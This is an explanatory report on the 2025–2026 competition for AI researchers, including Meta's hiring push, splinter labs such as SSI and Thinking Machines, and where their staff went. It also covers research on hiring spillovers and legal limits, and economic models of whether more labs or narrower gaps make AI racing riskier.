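# The 2025 AI talent war, new labs founded by departing researchers, and the race to build advanced AI

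## What did Meta do in 2025, and what became of the people and labs it pursued?

In the AI talent war of 2025, technology companies competed for the small number of researchers who know how to train the most capable AI models. Many of these researchers work at frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models that are among the most capable of their time. Some leave to found their own AI companies, called splinter labs. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent much of 2025 trying to buy two splinter labs and hiring from them and from its larger rivals. Its pay offers reportedly ranged from tens of millions of dollars to more than a billion.

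The episode intensified a dispute about racing, which means developing AI faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would choose if its rivals were not doing the same. People who worry about the hiring and the new labs argue that researchers carry know-how, much of it unpublished, to their next employer, and that a developer races harder the more capable its rivals are. Testing that argument requires knowing who moved, on what terms and for how long, and several of the best-known numbers are less reliable than the headlines suggested.

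### Two labs founded by people from OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had earlier worked on AI at Apple. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and Safe Superintelligence describes a safe version of it as the company's "one goal and one product". The founders chose to recruit in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv (Fortune, 2024). Investors put in $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation. SSI still had no public product or service at the time of the April round, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence raises $2B at $32B valuation*.

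Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta, the French company Mistral and other competitors. Her cofounders included Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, both from OpenAI, and Andrew Tulloch. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, became chief scientist. In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) calls this the largest seed round (a startup's first major funding) in Silicon Valley's history. The company's first product, Tinker, came out that October and lets customers fine-tune existing models, or train them further for a particular task. PYMNTS's *Meta Taps Thinking Machines Co-Founder to Boost AI Expertise* quotes the company's stated aim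 of allowing "more people to do research on cutting-edge models".

### The hiring push

Meta already had a family of open-weight models, Llama, whose trained parameters anyone could download, run and build on. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had "fudged" some of the results. Meta also delayed Behemoth, a larger model, because its leaders doubted the model's abilities. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then took over the recruiting himself. He invited researchers and engineers from other companies to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe to talk about offers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Shibu's *Meta Poaches the CEO of a $32 Billion AI Startup* (2025).

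In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models and tests the models. Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as its first chief AI officer. Because Meta also got nearly half of a working business, the $14.3 billion can't all be counted as the price of hiring him. Wang became the head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Zuckerberg announced on June 30.

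Meta had meanwhile tried to buy SSI. Shibu cites CNBC's sources as saying that Sutskever turned down both the acquisition and a job at Meta. Meta then opened talks with Gross, SSI's chief executive, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, who together ran the venture capital firm NFDG. The $32 billion figure that usually accompanies this story is SSI's valuation from its April funding round, not a bid. It is not known how much Meta was prepared to pay.

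Gross left SSI at the end of June for Meta's new division. Sutskever, who took over as chief executive and kept charge of SSI's technical teams, confirmed the departure on July 3 and wrote that SSI was "focused on seeing our work through". Alongside the hiring, the Wall Street Journal reported, Meta had offered to buy out some investors in NFDG, a fund that owned a stake in SSI, for up to 49 percent of the fund's holdings. Meta could thus end up with an indirect share of SSI, which had rejected its attempt to buy the whole company. Meta would not receive information from the companies in the fund, according to the Journal's report as summarized in SiliconANGLE's *Safe Superintelligence CEO Daniel Gross joins Meta’s new AI lab* (2025).

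OpenAI lost people who worked more directly on its models. On June 27 Meta signed Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's Perception team, and the researchers Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune carried. Three days later, Zuckerberg named eleven recruits in the memo that introduced the new division.

Murati also rejected an approach from Meta. The Next Web says Meta reportedly bid about $1 billion for Thinking Machines, but it gives no source, and the figure is hard to reconcile with investors' $12 billion valuation of the company in July. The same article concludes that Meta was willing to spend more on the lab's members individually than it had offered for the whole company. That comparison is weak evidence because both figures are unconfirmed.

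Meta's recruiting of individuals is better documented. According to CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit*, Zuckerberg courted more than a dozen Thinking Machines engineers. Tulloch was his most visible target. He at first declined, but on October 10, 2025, he told colleagues he was leaving for Meta. A Thinking Machines spokeswoman attributed the decision to personal reasons. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* also says Meta approached him after the failed acquisition.

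Accounts of his earlier career conflict. CTech reports that he left Meta in 2023, after 11 years, to found Thinking Machines with Murati, but the company did not exist in 2023. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, more plausibly reports that he went from Meta to OpenAI in 2023 and joined Murati at the beginning of 2025. If that is right, his October move took him back to the company where he had spent most of his career.

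### What the pay figures refer to

The most repeated figure for Meta's offers came from Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI. In June 2025 he said that Meta had tried to recruit his researchers with signing bonuses of $100 million and even larger pay packages, and that the offers had failed. He had an interest in making them sound both extravagant and unsuccessful. Nusca and Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, pointed out that the four hires from OpenAI made him at least partly wrong about the offers failing. Bloomberg gave some outside support for the amounts, reporting the same month that Meta was offering pay of up to nine figures.

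Neither statement shows what a typical recruit was paid. Shibu quotes Deedy Das, a venture capitalist who had heard of three cases in one week of Meta losing researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic despite offering $2 million or more. His account is secondhand, but it suggests that very few people received nine-figure offers. Press reports that summer put the package for one of them, the young researcher Matt Deitke, at $250 million.

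The largest figure is for Tulloch, whose package could have reached $1.5 billion over six years "with top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance", according to PYMNTS's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A Meta spokesperson called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" but, in these accounts, did not supply a correct one.

CTech dates the Journal's report to October 2025, but PYMNTS, writing that same month, calls it an earlier report about an offer Tulloch had declined. The order matters because later articles attach the $1.5 billion to the job he took instead of the offer he refused. The Next Web, for instance, writes that he "reportedly received" it. He may have, but he could just as well have accepted different terms in October.

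Headline totals like these are accurate only if the employee stays to the end, earns the bonuses, and holds shares whose price moves as assumed. Such packages combine salary and bonuses with company shares that vest, or pass to the employee in instalments, over several years of service. Shares worth $300 million at signing would be worth $900 million if the price tripled before they vested, or $150 million if it halved. An employee who left after one year of a six-year package would receive only a sixth of the shares, if they vested evenly.

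Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have offered researchers large stock packages with accelerated vesting, so that some can turn shares into cash within months. A new lab founded by departing researchers would find this hard to match. It can give its founding team shares that may one day be worth billions, but those shares are riskier than stock in a public company, and few young labs can afford to pay many employees the cash salaries of an established one.

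### The labs after the raid

Thinking Machines soon lost more of its founders. On January 14, 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team, were returning to OpenAI. Murati told her staff that Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to Core Memory. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, that Murati fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns. By the end of the week, at least two more researchers were reported to be leaving, one of them for OpenAI.

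A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration over the direction of the company's products, but said the company had since dealt with it. Kahn and Goldman suggest that a shortage of computing power was another reason, because the established labs buy AI chips in such volume that they get them first. These are informed guesses about other people's motives, but they fit the fact that most moves at that point were from the young lab to richer ones.

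By April 2026, five founding members of Thinking Machines had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI, by The Next Web's count. The latest to join Meta was Joshua Gross (not SSI's Daniel Gross), an engineer who had built Tinker. But Murati and Schulman stayed, and Soumith Chintala, who had created the widely used AI software PyTorch at Meta, became chief technology officer. In March, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced what it called a significant investment in the lab and a plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of its next computing systems there. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026.

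SSI has kept its other two founders and has still released nothing. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment and a partnership that would expand SSI's computing power about tenfold, and named Sutskever and Levy as the company's leaders. NVIDIA did not disclose the amount, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. Totals for SSI's funding therefore differ. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion, while FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* gives about $8 billion, the sum of the two earlier rounds and the reported NVIDIA investment. Both put the staff at around 50.

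The Globes article appeared in late August, after Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said that a first model would arrive within days. No launch followed. In the autumn, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated an 8 percent chance that SSI would release or announce anything before the end of 2026, and a 42 percent chance that it would stay silent through 2028.

Meta also reorganized its AI research and lost some of its own researchers. In August 2025 it split the new division into four groups, and in October it cut about 600 jobs from its older research unit and its AI infrastructure teams. LeCun left in November, after 12 years as chief AI scientist, when Meta asked him to report to Wang, whom he called "young and inexperienced" in an interview with the Financial Times. He then raised $1 billion for a new company in Paris, AMI Labs, and drew its founding team almost entirely from Meta's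 researchers. Meta's hiring campaign had thus helped to create another splinter lab. Meta's new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

Google became the main source of departures in 2026. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, left to found Ineffable Intelligence. In June Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, two years after Google brought him back through a licensing deal with his startup for a reported $2.7 billion. Within days John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Google's shares fell more than 5 percent the following Monday, a drop that *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) links to the news. In August Jeff Dean, who had been at Google since 1999, left with several other researchers to start a company. Google's parent, Alphabet, helped fund the startup, according to press accounts gathered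 in The Week's *Google* (2026), so he seems to have left on good terms. In the same shake-up, Demis Hassabis gave up daily management of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist.

Tulloch resigned from Meta in September 2026, less than a year after joining, and gave no reason. If any shares in his contract vested evenly over six years, he would have earned roughly 15 percent of them, though his actual schedule may have been faster or slower. Around the same time, Zoph left OpenAI for Google and Metz left OpenAI for Meta. Metz had worked for Thinking Machines, OpenAI and Meta within a year.

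## How much frontier know-how moves with a researcher?

Researchers who change labs can't lawfully take their old employer's code or data, but they can take what they remember, which can be very valuable in AI. A large training run uses thousands of chips for months, so labs test most ideas in smaller runs first, and many of those ideas fail. If a lab has tried forty changes to its training method and found three that help, a researcher who remembers those three can spare the next employer thirty-seven failed experiments, few of which will ever appear in a paper.

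Researchers also remember training recipes, such as how much web text, code and mathematics to mix into the data, how to order the stages of training, and what to do when a run becomes unstable. Senior people know how to organize a large run, including when to stop adding improvements and when to start over.

A researcher who changes labs leaves behind the code, the cleaned data, the chips and the rest of the team. The methods they remember may not work at the new lab, because settings that suit one lab's software and data don't always suit another's. Those methods also become outdated as the old lab keeps experimenting. But the old lab rarely loses the knowledge, because colleagues who stay usually have it too. A move therefore tends to narrow the gap between two labs by improving the weaker one, which is why people who worry about racing care about it.

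### Learning by hiring

Economists call it "learning by hiring" when a firm gains knowledge by recruiting people who acquired it elsewhere. The classic evidence comes from patents, which name their inventors and cite the earlier patents they build on, so economists can follow both the people and the ideas. In a 1999 study of patents for important semiconductor inventions, Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut found that knowledge tended to stay within certain regions, especially Silicon Valley, and that engineers who moved between local firms helped spread it there.

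In 2003 Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. They found that engineers were more likely to bring knowledge with them when their expertise was far from what the new employer already knew. If the same is true of AI, a lab gains much more from recruits who have mastered a technique it lacks than from extra people in areas where it is already strong.

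Patents are a poor guide to frontier AI because labs mostly keep their training methods secret. Two recent studies use employment records instead. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on a database of about 535 million such records to map the movement of AI workers between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. It counts a job as AI-related if the title or description contains any of 213 terms, and it maps the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia separately.

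AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The top tenth of companies by hiring made 55.8 percent of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. Their share of other hiring stayed around 83 percent, so AI hiring was becoming more like the rest. The leading group also changed faster in AI. In an average year, 72.6 percent of the American companies at the core of the AI network stayed there, compared with 90.5 percent for other kinds of work.

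Li and colleagues then scored each company's position with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A company scores high if it attracts workers from other high-scoring companies. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with a 2.3 percent higher company value the following year, after controlling for assets and the numbers of AI and other employees. The link with earnings was weaker and could be due to chance. Knowledge that recruits brought could explain the higher valuations, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could instead be good business prospects, which attract both workers and investors.

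Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, came closer to measuring the learning itself. They traced AI workers who left about 16,000 firms for American listed companies between 2010 and 2023. For 3,502 listed companies, they estimated whether hiring from employers with a large share of AI staff went with higher sales than labor, capital and materials would predict. Doubling that share was associated with sales only about a third of a percent higher. Earlier studies had found effects four to six times as large for ordinary IT workers. Wang and colleagues still describe AI spillovers as two to three times larger than IT spillovers, because they adjust for workforce size and there were only about a tenth as many AI workers.

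Successful companies may recruit from better places. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete agreements. Enforcement affects who can change jobs but shouldn't otherwise affect the hiring company's sales. The effect remained positive, but its size changed so much that they rely only on its direction.

They also found that the gains came mainly from people who had worked in flat organizations, with few layers of management. If I were a recruiter, the arithmetic behind this result would make me wary of it.

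The study measures flatness as employees per management level and recognizes at most 12 levels, so very large companies tend to count as flat. The finding may partly mean that recruits from big employers bring more with them.

Both studies end before the 2025 hiring push, and neither can directly measure whether training secrets moved. Li and colleagues include only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and every splinter lab. Counting job titles also gives a bank's data scientist the same weight as someone who has led a frontier training run. The studies make it plausible that AI knowledge travels with workers across the economy, but for frontier labs, what happened to the models after researchers moved is better evidence.

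### Meta's models after the hiring push

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg announced the new division. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' general index of capability, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the company's *Muse Spark* (2026). Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 on its release a year earlier. Muse Spark's fourth place is more informative than the jump in points, because Llama 4 did not reason step by step before answering, and other developers' models had also improved in the meantime. Muse Spark was weaker at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta acknowledged gaps there and in coding.

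The recruits plausibly made a difference. Meta already had plenty of chips when it trained Llama 4. Zuckerberg had described a cluster of more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 processors. Several of the people Meta then hired from OpenAI had worked on reasoning models, a kind of model Meta had not yet released. Song, Almeida and Wu would expect a firm to learn most from a recruit in that situation.

But Meta made many other changes at the same time. It bought a stake in a major supplier of training data, reorganized its teams and redesigned its models. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta presented Muse Spark as proof that the new design worked and could support larger models. Meta AI Research's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which introduced a stronger model that October, describes a 14-month overhaul in which Meta rebuilt its technical systems "from first principles". Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus,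 a gigawatt-scale data center. The recruits presumably shaped much of the overhaul and would have achieved little without Meta's chips, so their contribution can't be cleanly separated from either.

A comparison with Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, suggests that Meta didn't need to hire on the scale it did. In August 2026, Meta's updated Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54, tied for third among American labs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, though the company had run no comparable campaign to recruit from OpenAI. The leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 61.

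Meta's position since then has depended heavily on the test. In Meta's own table, the most capable version of Muse Wonder scored 56 on the index, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's tests and based more of it on questions that developers can't see in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places on the new version, and a Google model came next at 50.

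The standard version of Muse Wonder scored 44 on the revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Because the index was revised, that score isn't comparable with Muse Spark's 52 in April and doesn't mean Meta's models got worse. Muse Wonder is still 18 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second place to Claude Fable 5.2 in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta competes better on price, with some of the cheapest models for their level of capability. The hiring push may have helped Meta reach the leaders' earlier level, but it did not enable Meta to keep up as they advanced.

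### What Thinking Machines took from open models

Thinking Machines started with little more than the experience its people had gained at OpenAI and elsewhere. Its first model, Inkling, which it released on July 15, 2026, nevertheless drew its design from DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China. For post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, the lab also used synthetic data (training text written by a model) from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

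DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many specialized parts, only a few of which work on any one piece of text. This allows the model to be very large without needing proportionately more computation to run. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed technical report in December 2024. The design was an obvious choice for a young lab short of computing power because it was free and already worked at scale. It was also legally safer than anything that resembled a former employer's confidential design.

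Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and training a model of that size takes skill even with a borrowed design, so the researchers' experience surely helped. But it wasn't enough to reach the frontier. At its release, Inkling was the strongest open-weight model from outside China, though it trailed the best Chinese ones. The lab also didn't depend on keeping all of its founders, since Tulloch, Zoph and Metz had left months before the release.

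### Other ways for know-how to spread

Published research is available to every lab at once. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and every frontier lab has built on it. Labs have since become more secretive about their best models, which makes what a recruit remembers more valuable. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its 2023 report on the model.

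Releasing a model's weights reveals the finished product and its design, but not the failed attempts behind it and usually not the training data. Open-weight models also lag behind the best closed models. In late October 2026, the best models with downloadable weights scored 26 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' revised index. The gap was 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro is included, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. On the previous version of the index the gap had been only 3 points, so it is unclear how far behind open-weight models are.

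Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can transfer abilities from a closed model without anyone changing jobs, because it requires only access to the model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale. If the accusation is right, some of what Thinking Machines learned from Moonshot's Kimi may have originated in another American lab. Distillation is less useful for overtaking the leader, because it transfers a model's abilities but not the method its developers would use to build the next one.

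Labs also make the same discoveries independently. OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with a paper that explained how to train it. DeepSeek had hired mostly from Chinese universities, not from OpenAI. Its work may not have been fully independent, though, since OpenAI suspected it of distilling OpenAI's models, and o1 had already shown everyone that the approach was worth pursuing.

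A recruit can convey know-how faster and in more detail than these channels. A lab far behind the frontier can get most of what it needs for free from papers and open models. Recruits should matter most to a rich lab that is slightly behind the leaders, has already used what is public, and has the chips to apply what the recruits know. Meta fit this description well in 2025.

### What the law allows

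California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, does little to stop people from taking their experience to a competitor. Since 1872 its law has voided contracts that bar someone from a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the ban has expressly covered agreements that employees signed in other states. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes more frequent job changes among California's IT workers to this rule. California courts also will not bar a researcher from a new job on the grounds that they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets there.

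Trade-secret law still protects confidential information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, such as source code or a dataset, but it doesn't cover a person's general skill. Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to classify. A company may claim it as a secret, but misuse is difficult to prove when the only sign of it is an experiment that the new lab never ran.

In August 2025, Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files that July, shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had recruited xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that the complaint described what former employees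 did but didn't show misconduct by OpenAI. A company that sues a competitor for hiring its employees to get secrets thus has to show more than that the employees took files and then joined the competitor.

British law gives employers more power to restrict departing staff. Courts there can enforce a non-compete agreement if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Employers can also require long notice periods and pay departing staff to stay at home, known as garden leave. In April 2025, press reports described non-competes of up to a year for some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain. A year is a long time in this field. Muse Spark 1.2, for example, was Meta's third release in four months. After a year away, a researcher would still know how to organize a large training run, but many of the specific recipes they knew would be out of date.

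## Does one more lab make the race more dangerous?

People who worry that splinter labs and poaching lead to more racing may mean any of three things. A new lab can bring in money and chips that weren't being used for frontier AI. More labs can split a fixed supply of researchers and chips. Or researchers can move between existing labs, which adds no competitor but narrows the gap between them.

Real cases usually combine these events. Thinking Machines, for example, raised new money but took its researchers from other labs. It still helps to consider the events separately, because theorists have modeled each and the answers differ.

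### Trading safety for speed

In the oldest and simplest of these models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

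A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, the largest possible skill gap between teams is ten times the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions, so dropping them rarely changes who wins.

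Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Lowering safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, but it also makes its AI more likely to fail in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at complete safety if that ratio is 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, and so gives up less by making its own victory more dangerous.

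Extra teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and in a large field the winner is unlikely to be weak. If skill matters little, extra teams still add to the risk. But with μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a 2.1 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

In this model, each extra team adds its own capability without reducing the other teams' capability. This assumption fits a new lab with new resources better than one that has just hired away another lab's staff.

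### Splitting the same people and chips

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes "doom" less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in doom if someone reaches it.

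This most closely describes a splinter lab in its first months, when its researchers have just left other labs. It applies less clearly to chips, because factories can't make many more of them in a few months but can over several years.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. When there are more firms than that, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race.

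Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning safely is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −100, and whoever reaches AGI has a 15 percent chance of causing one. Winning the race is then worth 8.5 − 15, or −6.5, on average. If a rival wins, the firm faces the same 15 percent chance of catastrophe with no chance of the gain, which is worth −15. The firm would prefer that nobody raced, but if somebody will, it would rather be the winner.

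Whether more money makes the race more dangerous also depends on the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, some of the extra goes into safety and the chance of doom falls, but if there are more, it rises. A large investment in existing labs could therefore raise or lower the risk, and it's hard to tell which, because the critical number depends on things like how much firms stand to lose in a catastrophe.

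An additional lab is not always harmful in this model. A government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could lead private firms to be more cautious. SSI's founders might hope for a similar effect, but a private lab would have to convince its rivals that it would go slowly.

### A new lab with its own chips

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a race in which each new lab brings its own computing power without reducing any other lab's. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A lower share lengthens the period, which gives safety researchers more time to learn how to make every later system less dangerous but also prolongs exposure to systems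 that are already dangerous. In the baseline, the added knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer exposure increases it.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe. A total of 1.39, for example, corresponds to a 75 percent probability. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if such a month, taken by every lab, would reduce this total by at least

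Nr + κ(N−1)Π/(Π+NB).

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or what a lab loses simply by being paid a month later.
- Π is a commercial prize that one lab will win, such as leadership of the market.
- B is what each lab will be worth without the prize, if there is no catastrophe.
- κ sets how much the prize depends on speed. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

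The term Nr arises because a lab that slows down alone reduces only its own part of the hazard, one Nth of the total. A month of delay therefore has to save N times as much across the industry before it is worthwhile for one lab. The other term reflects what a lab loses by falling behind. Any of its N−1 rivals might take the prize, and Π/(Π+NB) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. That share shrinks as labs join, but N−1 grows faster, so the whole hurdle rises.

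The table below gives Gan's calculations for Π = 3B, r = 0.25 percent and κ = 7.5 percent a month. The last row is for a common rule that sets one pace for all the labs in their joint interest.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
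| Four labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers are the inputs and outputs of a scenario, not estimates of real risk. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets κ to produce that result. The three-lab row is therefore the model's starting point, and the model calculates only how the numbers change when a lab leaves or joins. It also caps that change by reserving 5 percent of computing power for safety work, so four labs already race as hard as the model allows and a fifth makes no difference.

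If the starting probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle for three labs drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. Racing labs still move faster than they would jointly choose, but the common rule lowers the risk by only 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline.

The table also rests on a stranger assumption, that at any given pace the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are, as if each newcomer made the others' systems a little safer. Gan assumes this to isolate the effect on incentives, but it's hard to believe as a description of the world, because four labs running dangerous systems have more chances of an accident than two.

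Gan therefore also tries a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, and an extra lab can make the others slow down. Gan's formula puts the hurdle at 8.3 percent for three labs, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. As the field grows, each lab's chance of the prize shrinks while B, which it would lose in a catastrophe, stays the same, so it has less reason to take risks. But four labs at the three-lab pace would create a third more hazard than three, and the slowdown is too small to offset this. In Gan's calibrated cases, which run from one lab to five, total risk rises with every added lab. Gan presents this as a numerical result and not a theorem, so other inputs could change it.

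Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about a single cautious lab. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. More competitors may weaken the response further. When one lab holds back slightly, its rivals follow only if the prize is worth more than N(N−2) times B, where N is the number of labs. That threshold is 3B for three labs and 8B for four. If the prize is worth less, the rivals speed up if they can.

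### When researchers narrow the gap

Hiring between existing labs doesn't change the number of teams (N), so its effect on the race depends on the capability gap between competitors. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and how safely it does so depends on its lead over the second team.

If the leader has a lead of Δ and a safety level of s, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, and winning would then be worth roughly s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that safe, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the second team to gamble. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the second team hires well and halves the lead, the leader's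 safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster triples to 60 percent.

This is the strongest theoretical support for the worry about poaching, but it applies only to moves that change the gap between the top two teams. Meta's rise to fourth place in April 2026 would not have changed the risk in this model, because Meta wasn't close enough to threaten the leader. When the leader does the hiring, its lead grows and the risk falls.

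*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how people behave when they are ahead or behind. The 338 participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they increased the risk of a setback at the end for a player who won or tied.

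Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference to how often people played unsafe, and neither did their general attitude to risk. After these planned tests, Fernández Domingos and Han explored the data for other patterns. The most robust result was that players were more likely to play unsafe just after their opponent had. There was weaker evidence, which remains thin, that players who were ahead tended to play safer and those behind took more risks. The effect of a lead held when both players had just played safe, and it was statistically significant only in the version of the analysis that accounted for each player's first move.

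Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't settle how poaching affects the risk. Closing the gap makes the leader less comfortable and the laggard less desperate, but Armstrong and colleagues' model includes only the risk the leader takes.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what an extra competitor does, although its players were language models. Seven models played similar races, and unsafe play didn't rise steadily as the number of players rose from three to five. Some models could recite the rules but made mistakes about the state of the race, so their choices are weak evidence.

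Hiring spreads findings as well as narrowing gaps. In Gan's model, if every lab published every capability finding immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so there would be nothing to gain from speed. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's systems together, so the lab would take into account all the hazard its work created, instead of only one Nth of it.

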